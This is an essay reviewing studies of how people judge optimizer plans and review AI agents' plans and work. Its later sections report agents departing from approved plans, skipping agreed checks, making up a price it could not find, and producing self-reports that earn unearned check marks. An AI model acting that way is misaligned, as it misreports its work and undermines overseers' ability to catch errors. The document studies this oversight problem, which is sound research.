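In *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026) studied how Ruhr University Bochum in Germany could supply itself with energy without greenhouse gas emissions in 2045. The university has about 37,600 students and uses as much energy as 12,000 households.

The researchers first interviewed 16 people, including university managers, building operators, staff, students, energy experts and members of a climate initiative. The interviews produced eleven measures of a good plan. Besides costs, these included exposure to energy price swings, land use, regulatory burden and the number of fuel trucks crossing the campus.

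The researchers then used the measures to guide the search. For most of them, they listed the technologies that raise it most and those that raise it least. The optimizer used these groups as much or as little as possible while keeping total cost within 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the minimum. The researchers also varied one technology at a time, as such studies usually do. Together with the cheapest plan, this produced 691 alternatives. Varying the groups based on people's objectives clearly widened the range on four measures, including investment costs and the campus area needed. On most of the others, varying single technologies had already covered nearly the whole range.

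Twelve of the 16 stakeholders gave a second interview about how much each measure mattered to them and how they would trade one against another. Two of them answered jointly, which left eleven sets of preferences, and software used these to rank all 691 plans. The stakeholders didn't read the plans. Bergup and colleagues note that participants in an earlier study had found such a large set difficult to interpret.

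Most of the participants refused to let a very good result on one measure fully make up for a bad result on another. The researchers therefore scored each plan with

V = (Σⱼ wⱼvⱼᵞ)^(1/γ), where γ = 0.2.

Here vⱼ is the plan's result on measure j, from 0 to 1, and wⱼ is the weight a stakeholder gave that measure. If two measures have equal weight, a plan with results of 1 and 0.1 has a plain average of 0.55, but this formula gives it 0.36. A plan with 0.5 on both gets 0.5 and ranks higher.

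The cheapest plan ranked between about 50th and 200th for each of the eleven stakeholders. It was in the top tenth for only three of them, and no plan was in the top tenth for all eleven. Stakeholders agreed on some components. All of their top plans used a deep geothermal plant and the waste heat from the university's data center at full capacity, although many of the 691 alternatives did not. They disagreed mainly over whether the remaining heat should come from electricity or biomass, and their views on this didn't follow their institutional roles.

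This shows that people who consider more than cost may prefer a more expensive plan. It is weaker evidence that alternatives help people find omissions, because the researchers applied the stakeholders' preferences only to the plans' scores on eleven measures, and nobody had a chance to look at a plan and notice something odd. The interviews revealed omissions that generating 691 plans did not fix. Several people said that the reliability of the energy system was important, but the researchers didn't model it, so it played no part in the rankings. Participants also suggested storing heat and using waste heat from a nearby wastewater plant, but the study had no data for either.

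### Finding a cost that the model leaves out

Contrastive and counterfactual answers come from the same model as the plan, so they repeat its omissions. When the manager asks for four routine sessions, the computer reports that they would lower the plan's score by 9 points. If the model included nursing, they would raise it by 3. The answer is faithful to the model but would probably lead the manager to drop a good idea. Like model reconciliation, this approach treats the reviewer's different expectation as something to explain away.

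A reviewer may be unable to ask the right question, because X-MILP's question templates refer to decisions in the model, such as when an activity ends. If the model contains nothing about the ward, the templates can't express "Why will the ward be so full on Tuesday night?" If the software reported this failure, the reviewer could learn that the model leaves out the ward. A language model that replaced the question with the nearest one it could answer would hide that omission.

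These answers are more useful to somebody who already suspects an omission. The night nurse knows that three extra complex sessions need 12 points' worth of nursing, so if the contrastive answer puts their benefit at 9 points, the nurse can see that they aren't worth holding. The counterfactual answer shows how large an omission must be to matter. The threshold here is again 3 points per complex session, so an omission of half a point can be ignored.

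Near-optimal alternatives can help a reviewer who doesn't yet suspect a problem. They show where the plan could change and still score almost as well, and the reviewer can then apply knowledge that the model lacks. The best evidence for this comes from a case in which a more detailed model took the reviewer's place. Crozier (2025), in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness*, studied which lines an electricity grid should switch on or off. Optimizers usually solve this problem with simplified physics that ignores voltage limits. Crozier chose 13 scenarios in which the optimizer's plan was unworkable under the full physics, no matter how the power stations adjusted their output. The search allowed only alternatives with the same stated cost as the original plan, and in all 13 scenarios some of these were workable.

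Success depended heavily on the direction of the search. A standard method steers away from lines that earlier plans had used, and it tended to switch off more and more lines. On the smaller of two grids, it found at least 22 workable plans in every scenario. On the larger grid, it found none in seven of the nine scenarios, while a version that rewarded switching on unused lines found several in all nine. Neither method was reliable on both grids. Planners who don't know what the model has left out can't know which direction to search in, so trying several is a sensible precaution.

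Crozier could also test every alternative automatically, in about two seconds or less on average. A clinic has no program that accounts for its night nurses, so it can only ask people, who won't look through hundreds of plans. It could show them three or four that differ in ways they understand, such as the number of complex sessions, along with what every plan within the margin has in common. If the head nurse then says the ward can manage only three complex sessions a week, the manager knows no plan within 10% of the optimum will work. The clinic would have to accept a 25% loss on the stated objective or correct the objective.

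## Experiments with people judging optimized solutions

A clinic that shows its head nurse four alternative plans still depends on the nurse's judgment of them. Researchers have asked people which of two plans or explanations they prefer, whether a plan is optimal, how to repair a faulty one, and whether the data behind it contain errors. The last task is closest to the clinic's problem, because the clinic's plan was optimal for a wrong model. Most of the experiments measured something else, and in nearly all of them the model already included everything that mattered.

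### Choosing between equally good plans

Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Interpretability*, studied what makes people find one of two equally good plans easier to understand. They used packing problems, where the aim is to fit as much as possible into bins of limited size. A hospital faces a similar problem when it divides patients among nurses who can each take on only so much work.

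Suppose one bin holds 10 units and another holds 7, and the items have sizes 7, 5, 3 and 2. One optimal packing puts 7 and 3 in the large bin and 5 and 2 in the small one. Another puts 5, 3 and 2 in the large bin and 7 in the small one. Both fill the bins completely. The researchers compared packings like these on three measures:

- Distance from a greedy packing. The greedy rule starts with the largest bin, keeps adding the largest remaining item that fits, and then moves on to the next bin. The distance counts the item-to-bin assignments that someone would have to remove or add to turn one packing into the other. In the example, the greedy rule produces the packing with 7 and 3 in the large bin, so that packing has a distance of 0. The other has a distance of 6, because three items are in a different bin and moving each one takes a removal and an addition.
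- Complexity of the contents. This is low when bins hold few items and are nearly full or nearly empty. It tends to be higher when they hold many items or are half full.
- Disorder of the display. This is zero when the bins and the items both appear in order of size. Software can reduce it by sorting them, which leaves the packing itself unchanged.

The 73 participants, all online volunteers from the United States and Britain, first solved seven packing problems themselves and got feedback. They then looked at 25 pairs of packings and rated which was easier to understand, on a scale from "definitely left" to "definitely right". In almost every pair, the two packings were different but equally good. Each problem had four to six bins and seven to nine items. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and measures in advance, after an exploratory study of the same size.

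The analysis covered 1,668 judgments. When two packings were equal on every measure, participants chose the one on the right about 45% of the time. The table shows what happened when the packing on the right was more complex by one standard deviation, a typical difference between the packings in a pair.

| Measure on which the right-hand packing is more complex | Odds of preferring it | Probability of preferring it |
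|---|---|---|
| Distance from the greedy packing | 27% lower | 7.6 percentage points lower |
| Complexity of the contents | 21% lower | 5.7 percentage points lower |
| Disorder of the display | 31% lower | 8.8 percentage points lower |

These effects are reliable but modest. The measures and a control for overall visual layout together explained only about 8% of the variation in people's choices. The rest was not simply noise, because 64 of the 73 participants gave consistent answers on linked pairs. Most of what makes a packing look clear to people therefore remains unexplained.

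Half of the judgments took less than about 7.5 seconds, which is little time to add up the contents of every bin in two packings, so many participants probably judged by appearance. Pegler and colleagues acknowledge that the choices may partly reflect visual appeal. Of the measures, only a larger difference in distance from the greedy packing made people answer faster, by about 4% per standard deviation. Webcam recordings of where people looked showed no link with any of the measures.

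An optimizer could use these results to choose between equally good packings, and sorting the items for display doesn't make a packing any worse. We don't know whether either step would help a reviewer catch a mistake, since every packing in the experiment was correct. Sorted items might make an overfull bin stand out, or they might make the plan look so tidy that nobody adds up the numbers. Pegler and colleagues call for experiments in which people check constraints and detect errors. Abstract bins would still be a poor test of whether reviewers notice drawbacks missing from the optimizer's model, because participants have no outside knowledge of the bins like a head nurse has of a rota.

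People may also struggle to identify the optimal solution consistently. Pegler and colleagues cite as evidence a 2022 experiment by Kyritsis and colleagues on the travelling salesperson problem, the search for the shortest round trip through a set of points. A reviewer who wants to know whether a plan is optimal would do better to ask for a certificate or a bound.

### Preferring an explanation

People also tend to like short explanations. In *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*, Rachmut, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025) asked 130 online participants to imagine arranging two meetings with three colleagues. Each participant compared two explanations of why scheduling software had rejected an alternative schedule. Among those whose explanations cited two and three people's preferences, 64% found the shorter one easier to understand. Among those whose explanations cited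 two and four people's preferences, 81% did.

The software shortens an explanation by leaving out some of the rejected schedule's drawbacks, as long as the rest still show that it is worse. The short version is still correct for the model, but it gives a reviewer less to check. If the software has recorded a colleague's preference wrongly, nobody will notice the error from an explanation that leaves that colleague out. Participants in the experiment said which version was easier and which they would pass on to others, but they weren't tested on what they had learned from either.

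In *Explaining Preference-driven Schedules*, Pozanco, Mosca and colleagues (2022) compared computed explanations with human ones at the bank J.P. Morgan, which had to ration desks under COVID-19 restrictions. Ten managers and assistants who had used the bank's scheduling tool explained to a fictional employee, Edith, why she had no desk on the Thursday she wanted. They took more than three minutes on average, while the software took less than a second. None of the human explanations was complete or sound. A complete explanation would have given a reason for every occupied desk, and a sound one would have cited only preferences that ranked at least as high as Edith's under the bank's rules.

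Twenty-eight employees then chose the three most satisfying explanations from a list of six, three computed and three written by the managers and assistants. The computed ones received 55 of the 84 votes in Edith's case and 51 of 84 in a larger case with 20 employees. The researchers had picked the human explanations for variety, so the best ones might have received more votes.

The most popular human explanation, chosen by 17 of the 28 employees, was also the vaguest. The explanation given to Edith was that too many team members had asked for Thursday. But two of the five people who had desks that day, George and Charlie, had listed it neither as a preferred day nor as a day with an important meeting. They got desks because the bank gave priority to each person's minimum number of office days. The employees could not have known this because they saw only Edith's preferences and schedule.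 Their votes show which explanations people find satisfying, and reviewers can be satisfied with a wrong explanation.

### Judging whether a plan is optimal

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues tested whether people draw the right conclusion from an explanation. They used the scenario of the robot in the damaged building, where an explanation is a set of corrections to the commander's map.

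In the first experiment, 22 students took the robot's place and marked changes on a teammate's outdated map to convince the teammate that a given route was correct and optimal. Twelve had no other instructions, and they most often marked every difference between the two maps. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and they mostly marked just the corrections that made the route optimal. Model reconciliation computes the same minimal set, so it resembles what people do when asked to be brief. Many students also added written comments, and some compared the cost of the route with that of other routes, so they apparently didn't find map corrections alone sufficient.

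In the second experiment, 27 participants judged whether the robot's route on each of twelve maps was optimal or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and could buy an explanation for 5. The researchers report that those who bought an explanation were "overwhelmingly able to identify the correct choice".

Much of this success proves little about checking, because the correct answer was "optimal" whenever the explanation contained all the map differences or the minimal set that justified the route. In those cases, participants who believed the robot without checking would have been right every time. The better evidence comes from a more limited type of explanation, which corrected only the parts of the map that the route used. On four or five of the maps (the paper gives both numbers), these corrections showed that the robot could get through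 but not that its route was the best. Participants generally recognized the difference, so they were paying attention to what the corrections implied.

But all the corrections were true, so the experiment doesn't show what a commander would do if the robot's map were wrong and the commander's were right, as with the clinic manager who already counts the night nurses.

Most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown during the study. This trust was justified, since the robot never proposed an impossible route, but it might also have grown if some of the routes had been bad. *Supporting the Problem-Solving Loop* (Liu, Dwyer and colleagues, 2020) describes two earlier controlled studies in which feedback about how a solver was working led people to trust it too much. Letting people change the solutions themselves led to trust that better matched the solver's performance.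 A likely reason is that changing a solution is a small test of the solver, which watching a progress display doesn't provide. For example, someone might move a delivery to another van and see the total distance rise.

### Repairing a plan

Repair tasks require people to use an explanation, and the result is easier to score than a preference. In Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, six planning researchers tried to improve a delivery plan for two trucks with little fuel. One delivery was compulsory. There were also eleven wishes, such as taking a package to a certain house or carrying two packages in the same truck, but they conflicted so much that no plan could fulfill more than seven. Each wish was worth one to three points, and participants had ten attempts to find a plan with a high total.

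Three of the participants could ask why a plan did not fulfill a particular wish. In response, the tool listed the sets of wishes that no plan could fulfill together. All three reached 9 points, after 6.3 attempts on average. Of the three who could not ask questions, one gave up after five attempts with a low score, and the other two averaged 8.5 points after using all ten attempts.

The study is weak evidence because each group had only three people, and the researchers call it preliminary. The participants also worked in the research group that built the tool and already knew the method. Their complaints may be more useful than their scores. Almost all of them began by asking for a combination of things that no plan could satisfy, and the tool could not yet answer questions about why it had failed. A reviewer who has just asked for something impossible probably needs an explanation more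 than one looking at a finished plan.

Eifler and Hoffmann designed their tool for people who can't easily express their preferences as numbers, yet they had to assign points to the wishes to motivate and score the participants. They say this contradicts their own assumption. It also meant the participants had no reason to object to anything the point system left out.

A larger study took place at Terranova, an Italian company that makes software for utilities. Leigh, Letsios and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation*, gave 28 of its employees field-worker schedules that were inefficient or broke a rule. The employees had to repair them, as coordinators do when somebody calls in sick or a vehicle breaks down. Each employee worked on half of the questions by hand and half with a tool that drew the routes, suggested changes, and explained why a schedule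 was infeasible or inefficient. Four groups received the questions in different orders so that easy questions would not favor one method.

| | By hand | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 54% | 74% |
| Median time per question | 368 seconds | 71 seconds |

A fivefold gain in speed matters to an organization that has to reschedule work in the middle of the day. The study doesn't show how much of the gain came from the explanations, because the tool also suggested specific changes, and participants could accept these without reading the reasons for them.

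The scoring also favored the tool. A repaired schedule counted as correct if it passed the tool's checks, which participants who had the tool could use before they answered. The checks were not perfect. The tool's search method sometimes missed the best schedule, and some participants found better ones by hand. On one question, the tool recommended a suboptimal schedule, and Leigh and colleagues note that every respondent's answer was optimal by the tool's standards. Those who used the tool on that question seem to have accepted its assessment.

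Two other questions show the limits of this kind of help. In one, a job required two instruments that the schedule had given to different workers. The tool kept suggesting that somebody else take the job, which could not solve the problem. The solution was to move an instrument first, and only 29% of respondents produced a correct schedule. In the other, participants chose the best of three finished schedules, which is closer to what a reviewer does than repairing one. In one of its two versions, people did worse with the tool than without it. The answer was fairly easy to see from the routes, so the researchers suspect that downloading and comparing several schedules confused people.

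### Finding wrong data behind a valid plan

In *CE-MRS*, Schneider, Wu and colleagues (2024) planted errors in an optimizer's data and measured how many people could find. Four robots (a dump truck, two fire trucks and an ambulance) had to complete seven emergency tasks, such as clearing debris, rescuing people and defusing a bomb. The optimizer decided which robot did which task, in what order and by what route. It relied on tables that listed each robot's equipment, carrying capacity and speed, and what each task required.

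Each of the 22 participants, recruited at an American university, worked through six scenarios. Two had correct tables, and the researchers had planted five errors in each of the other four. The optimizer used the tables without checking them, so its plan could fit them and still be wrong for the actual robots.

The participants first judged whether each plan was sound without seeing any explanation. One group was right 70% of the time and the other 77%. Both results are modest, because two thirds of the scenarios contained errors and someone who called every plan faulty would have been right 67% of the time.

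Participants who suspected an error could then ask why a certain robot was not doing a certain task, and the software answered with a contrastive explanation. One group received explanations from the researchers' new system, CE-MRS, which compares the plan with the alternative in words and includes the relevant data. The other group received an older format, a table of how much time each task would gain or lose.

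Suppose the data give the ambulance a speed of 40 meters per second, when its real speed is 8. The optimizer assigns it to clear some debris, and a participant asks why the dump truck isn't doing the job. The older format reports that the alternative plan would take about 17 minutes longer and shows which tasks would cause the delay. CE-MRS adds that the debris would take 154% longer to clear because the ambulance travels at 40 meters per second and the dump truck at 4. A participant who knows the ambulance's real speed can then find the error. When a planted error made the alternative look impossible, the older format produced no comparison, while CE-MRS still listed what the robots could do and what the task required.

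| | CE-MRS | Older format |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that participants corrected | 62.7% | 29.5% |
| Unnecessary changes to the data, on average | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| Faulty scenarios with at least one error left at the end | 75% | 100% |
| Correct final judgments on whether the data were now right | 18.2% | 22.7% |

The new system more than doubled the share of errors that people corrected. The improvement was clear for errors in the robots' equipment and in the tasks' requirements. For errors in speed, the two groups did about equally well, perhaps because an exaggerated speed also makes the travel time look strange.

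The last row of the table is more troubling. After asking questions and making corrections, participants had to say whether the data were now correct or still contained errors they could not fix. In both groups, about four fifths of these judgments were wrong. Since most of the faulty scenarios still contained an error, participants would have done far better by always saying that errors remained. Schneider and colleagues find this unsurprising, because neither format is designed to help people judge a plan as a whole. But reviewers have to approve or reject the whole plan, and one who has just fixed three errors may feel that it has been thoroughly checked when two more remain.

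Each group had only eleven people, so the exact percentages are uncertain. No group worked without explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have done with just the plan and the data tables. CE-MRS seems to have helped largely because it showed people the few numbers they needed when they were wondering about them. An organization could try the same thing without new software by printing the figures that led to each surprising decision next to that decision.

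### From a wrong number to a missing one

Every error in the robot experiment was a wrong value in an existing field of a table. The clinic's equivalent would be a clerical limit of 18 hours typed as 81, which a manager could spot on a printout. The researchers made participants change values one at a time because they might otherwise have re-entered the whole table. A manager who retyped every number in the clinic's model would not discover that it omits the night nurses, because it has no number for them.

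People need to know the ward or the building to notice a missing cost, so the choice of participants matters. People who have never worked on a ward can tell researchers whether a rota looks tidy, but they are unlikely to ask who will be there at night. The employees at Terranova and J.P. Morgan had this kind of knowledge, but the researchers gave them invented cases that left little chance to use it. The cases were also small. A participant can think through seven tasks one by one, which nobody can do with the shifts of 300 nurses.

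None of these experiments deliberately left a relevant factor out of the model. Researchers could do this with the robot scenario by leaving refueling out of the tables, mentioning in the briefing that the robots have small tanks, and recording how many participants object to a plan in which the ambulance drives all day. Some participants could see the fastest plan and others a simpler one that takes ten minutes longer, to test whether more participants object when the plan is simpler. A few scenarios would need to have no omission, because otherwise a participant who rejected every plan would get a perfect score.

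## Experiments with people reviewing the plans and work of AI agents

The optimizer in the robot experiment worked from tables, so a participant who doubted its plan could search them for a wrong number. An AI agent often plans without such tables. For example, if the clinic asks an agent to fit in additional complex sessions next month, the agent might reply with a list of steps in ordinary language: look up the specialists' free days, add a complex session every Tuesday, update the booking system, and email the patients.

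The clinic's manager can follow every step but has little to calculate with. Nobody has written down an objective or constraints, so the plan has no score to confirm and the manager can't test it against the constraints. A certificate is also impossible, because it proves a claim about a model and there is no model here.

The agent may also do something other than what the manager approved. A solver's plan is the numbers that people will act on, whereas an agent's plan is text that a language model interprets again at each step. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) examined 717 cases in which an agent started from a plan they had rated as complete and correct. In 235 of them, about a third, the result was still wrong. Usually the agent had filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than today's models,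 so the failure rate is out of date, but newer agents depart from their plans too.

### Trusting a plausible plan

He and colleagues mainly studied whether people can tell which plans to trust. Their 248 online participants worked on six everyday tasks in a simulation. About half could edit the agent's plan before the agent started. Within each half, about half could approve or correct each action as the agent carried out the plan. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

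Three of the tasks began with a correct plan and three with a flawed one. The researchers counted a judgment as calibrated if the participant trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a flawed one.

| Task | Starting plan | Calibrated judgments (range across the four groups) | Correct results when the agent worked alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging currency | flawed | 11–27% | 0% |
| Paying a credit card bill | flawed | 11–21% | 78% |
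| Booking a TV repair | flawed | 3–10% | 44% |
| Setting alarms | correct | 80–97% | 95% |
| Booking flights | correct | 82–90% | 98% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | correct | 75–85% | 6% |

About half of the judgments were calibrated in every group. Someone who trusted all six starting plans without reading them would have done equally well.

The measure is sometimes harsh. The agent usually paid the credit card bill correctly despite its flawed plan, so a participant who trusted that plan was nearly right. The currency task is a clearer case of misplaced trust. The plan put the user's two transactions into one step, although the agent could perform only one action per step. Unless somebody split the step, the agent always missed a transaction. A tutorial had explained the rule, yet at least 80% of the participants who couldn't edit the plan trusted it.

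Letting people edit the plans did not make their trust better calibrated. On the currency task, it raised the share of correct results only from zero to between 10% and 13%. People also spoiled some correct plans. When the agent worked alone after the planning stage, it set the alarms correctly 95% of the time from the original plan and 75% of the time from plans that participants could edit.

He and colleagues suspect that the plans misled people by looking plausible, since they were neatly numbered and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant mostly left them alone because "they looked fine". The explanation is reasonable, but the experiment didn't test it, because no group saw the same plans in a rougher form.

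Approving each action helped most on the trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that contradicted the request when carrying it out. Participants could not have found this error by reading the plan, because the agent hadn't made it yet. Those who approved the actions one by one got a correct result 23% of the time, compared with 6% when the agent worked alone from the same plan, though most still let the error through.

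### Choosing the better of two plans

People who can't tell whether a single plan is sound might still recognize the better of two. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 126 people and 300 math and trivia questions. Language models wrote two plans for answering each question. Participants picked the plan they thought would help them more, then received one of the two at random and followed it using a calculator or a search engine. The researchers used the 4,388 attempts to estimate which plan led to faster and more accurate answers, adjusting for participants' skill.

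The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52% of the math questions and 56% of the trivia questions, compared with 50% expected by chance. Participants generally did about as well with a plan they had rejected as with one they had chosen, so differences in personal taste don't explain the result.

People's preferences followed the plans' appearance. They favored plans with fewer steps and, for trivia, plans that repeated words from the question. For one math problem, everyone preferred a tidy plan that led to a wrong answer over a correct plan that ended with a needless instruction to round the result. Other flaws appeared only when people used the plans. One trivia plan called for a single web search, while another called for two smaller ones. The single search led a user to an irrelevant page, but everyone who followed the other plan answered correctly.

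The estimates of helpfulness are uncertain because each plan had only about seven attempts, so even a perfect judge would not always have matched them. The participants also followed the plans themselves, which an agent's reviewer does not do. But a manager who approves an agent's plan because it is short and repeats the wording of the request is relying on features that were poor predictors of which plan would work better for these participants.

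### Information that the plan does not show

Coding agents often have a "plan mode", in which the agent reads the existing program, proposes changes and waits for approval before it edits anything. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about reviewing such plans. Six described skimming them, limiting the time they spent or letting them through. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the changes or expected to inspect the finished code. Accepting a plan for those reasons is sensible for code but less so for the clinic, because it can't take back an email to its patients.

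The interviews also showed that a plan's success can depend on information the plan doesn't contain. One practitioner described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki. Another said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head". A third said their main blind spot was whether the agent had received the right context. Participants often checked whether the agent had understood their request, which they could see from the plan, rather than whether its proposal would work.

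In the clinic, "add a complex session every Tuesday" may be exactly what the manager asked for, but rereading it won't reveal that the ward has no spare nurse on Tuesday nights. The clinic's original solver also left out the nurses, but its model was a short list of everything it considered, so a nurse could have seen that the ward was missing. The manager can't tell from the agent's plan whether the agent read the nursing contracts and found no problem or never opened them.

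Approving an agent's actions one at a time doesn't remove this difficulty. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside that action.

Felder and colleagues built a tool called Waypoint that makes more of this information visible. An agent using it must list the code, documents and outside systems it inspected, along with those it couldn't reach. It must also state the important assumptions behind the plan and label the support for each one: evidence in the program's files, a claim from a named source, a test the agent will run later, or nothing. For an assumption with no support, the agent must describe what will happen if it is false. Before showing the plan to anyone, the agent rereads it for unstated assumptions.

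The clinic's plan might then include the line "Assumes the ward can take one more patient on Tuesday nights; nursing contracts not consulted." A manager who read it could call the ward. But an agent can't report that it didn't read a wiki if it doesn't know the wiki exists, and it can't list a constraint that nobody has written down. Someone who knows about such a constraint has to read the assumption for the constraint to be noticed, so it matters who receives the plan.

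### Longer reviews and different comments

Felder and colleagues then compared Waypoint with the ordinary plan modes of two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Sixteen developers each reviewed plans for adding a trash folder and manual list reordering to a bookmark manager they had never seen before. They used Waypoint for one feature and the ordinary mode for the other, and worked on each plan until they thought an agent could carry it out reliably. Agents later implemented all 32 approved plans without human help.

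| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for review and revision | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Requests for tests or other evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Corrections or additions to the software's required behavior | 7 | 15 |
| Requests about how the plan was presented | 12 | 7 |
| Instructions about the agent's process or the session | 8 | 2 |
| Developers' requests that the agent followed in the code | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
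| Test cases the agent added, on average | 3.3 | 7.6 |

The row on requests the agent followed excludes requests about presentation or process. It counts only requests that made it into the approved plan and whose outcome the researchers could determine from the code, the tests or the record of the agent's actions.

With Waypoint, the developers asked for more substantive changes, but they also took more than twice as long on the task. They corrected the required behavior about once every 19 minutes with either tool, so the extra time alone could account for the additional corrections. They requested evidence more often with Waypoint, about once every 14 minutes compared with once every 22, probably because Waypoint lists checks at the end of each phase of the plan. These rates are rough because the times include periods when the agent was revising the plan.

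Every finished program passed the researchers' tests of the two features, as did 16 programs that agents had written without a plan. The reviews therefore made no measurable difference to the basic behavior these tests covered, but they did affect what the developers had added. One developer using the ordinary mode wanted the agent to compare its finished work with every requirement. The approved plan included this comparison, but the agent never made it. Most of the requests that agents ignored in the ordinary mode concerned tests, final checks or delivery in small stages. Their absence is easy to miss because a program can look finished without them.

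Agents may have followed more of the requests in Waypoint because it instructs them to run the agreed checks and attach evidence that they passed. The experiment can't separate the effect of this instruction from the effect of the developers' reviews, and the requests differed between the two tools.

In Felder and colleagues' experiment, 15 of the 16 developers said that Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do, and on average they were more willing to let the agent proceed when they used it. But their scores on a short quiz about the program and the plan did not differ significantly between the two tools. The experiment doesn't show whether Waypoint helps people find errors in plans, because the researchers did not plant any.

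### Listing requirements and assumptions

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people catch an agent's errors. It reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company. They mostly reviewed finished work, but they faced some of the same problems as someone reading a plan.

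In the first study, people used the agent with its normal display, a long record of steps, summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of them found the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price, and only two people noticed.

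For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A text explained the answer and linked to the supporting screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. But each display was tested on different tasks, so the errors in the specification's tasks may have been easier to catch.

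People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it can show sensible steps, such as visiting the right website and looking up the prices, even if the agent made up one of the prices.

The third study compared the normal display with a new one that added a specification to the full record. In the specification, a green check marked each requirement the agent had met, a yellow question mark each uncertain one, and a red cross each one the evidence contradicted. Clicking an entry led to the relevant part of the record. Every participant used both displays, and the researchers balanced the tasks between the two. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

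| | Normal display | With requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time taken when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The paper reports the percentages, times and confidence ratings, and the counts can be calculated from them. People caught the same number of errors with both displays. The small difference in overall accuracy came from two correct answers that participants wrongly rejected when using the normal display.

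The new display seemed to save time, although with twelve people the saving could be due to chance. The rise in confidence is more worrying because it was largest when people missed an error. The check marks may have caused this rise. The researchers based them on the agent's own account of its work, but they looked like the results of an inspection. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, a green check mark appeared beside that requirement.

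The list of assumptions is more promising, and participants praised it. A Washington resident who reads "Assumes the family does not live in Washington" can see what to correct without reading the record. Two participants worried that a short or empty list left something out. Their worry was sensible, because an agent that overlooks an assumption will also leave it off the list.

Participants in the third study could also use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves. This may have hidden a difference between the displays that would appear when reviewers have less time.

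### Checking without finding the error

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how people check an agent's work and where they go wrong. Thirty-six programmers each used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an error that made the supplied checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect, an error that the supplied checks did not reveal. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functionality.

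Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most of them had made some effort to check the code, as the researchers found by tracing what happened in each case.

| How far the participant got | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
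| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Resolved it | 26 |

Participants resolved two more defects without such a targeted check, which brings the total to 28.

The largest drop was from cases where people checked the code at all to cases where they checked something relevant. In 23 cases, people reran an example they already had or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. To think of that test, the programmer had to ask what could go wrong with refunds.

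In five cases, people produced a result that exposed the defect but didn't realize what it meant. Showing these people more evidence would not have been enough.

Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Success rates varied even more by task, from 8% to 75%, so the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

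These programmers also had an advantage over the clinic's manager, because they had a description of what the code had to do. The defects either violated those requirements or made the code fail in unusual cases. The manager has no written requirement that the ward have nurses at night.

### What changed how many errors people found

In these experiments, the clearest changes in detection came from events during the work, such as feedback. After participants finished their first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed them which of their solutions had been correct. Participants resolved 28% of silent defects before this feedback and 51% afterwards. More of their checks addressed a risk specific to the task, and they interpreted the results better, though they didn't check more often. Practice may also have contributed. Their confidence hardly changed, so they may have learned from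 the feedback how to look for errors but not how many they were still missing.

A visible failure may also make people more alert, though perhaps not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task in which the supplied checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

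A much larger experiment suggests that long runs of routine approvals do make people less alert. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused a coding agent's commands one at a time. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

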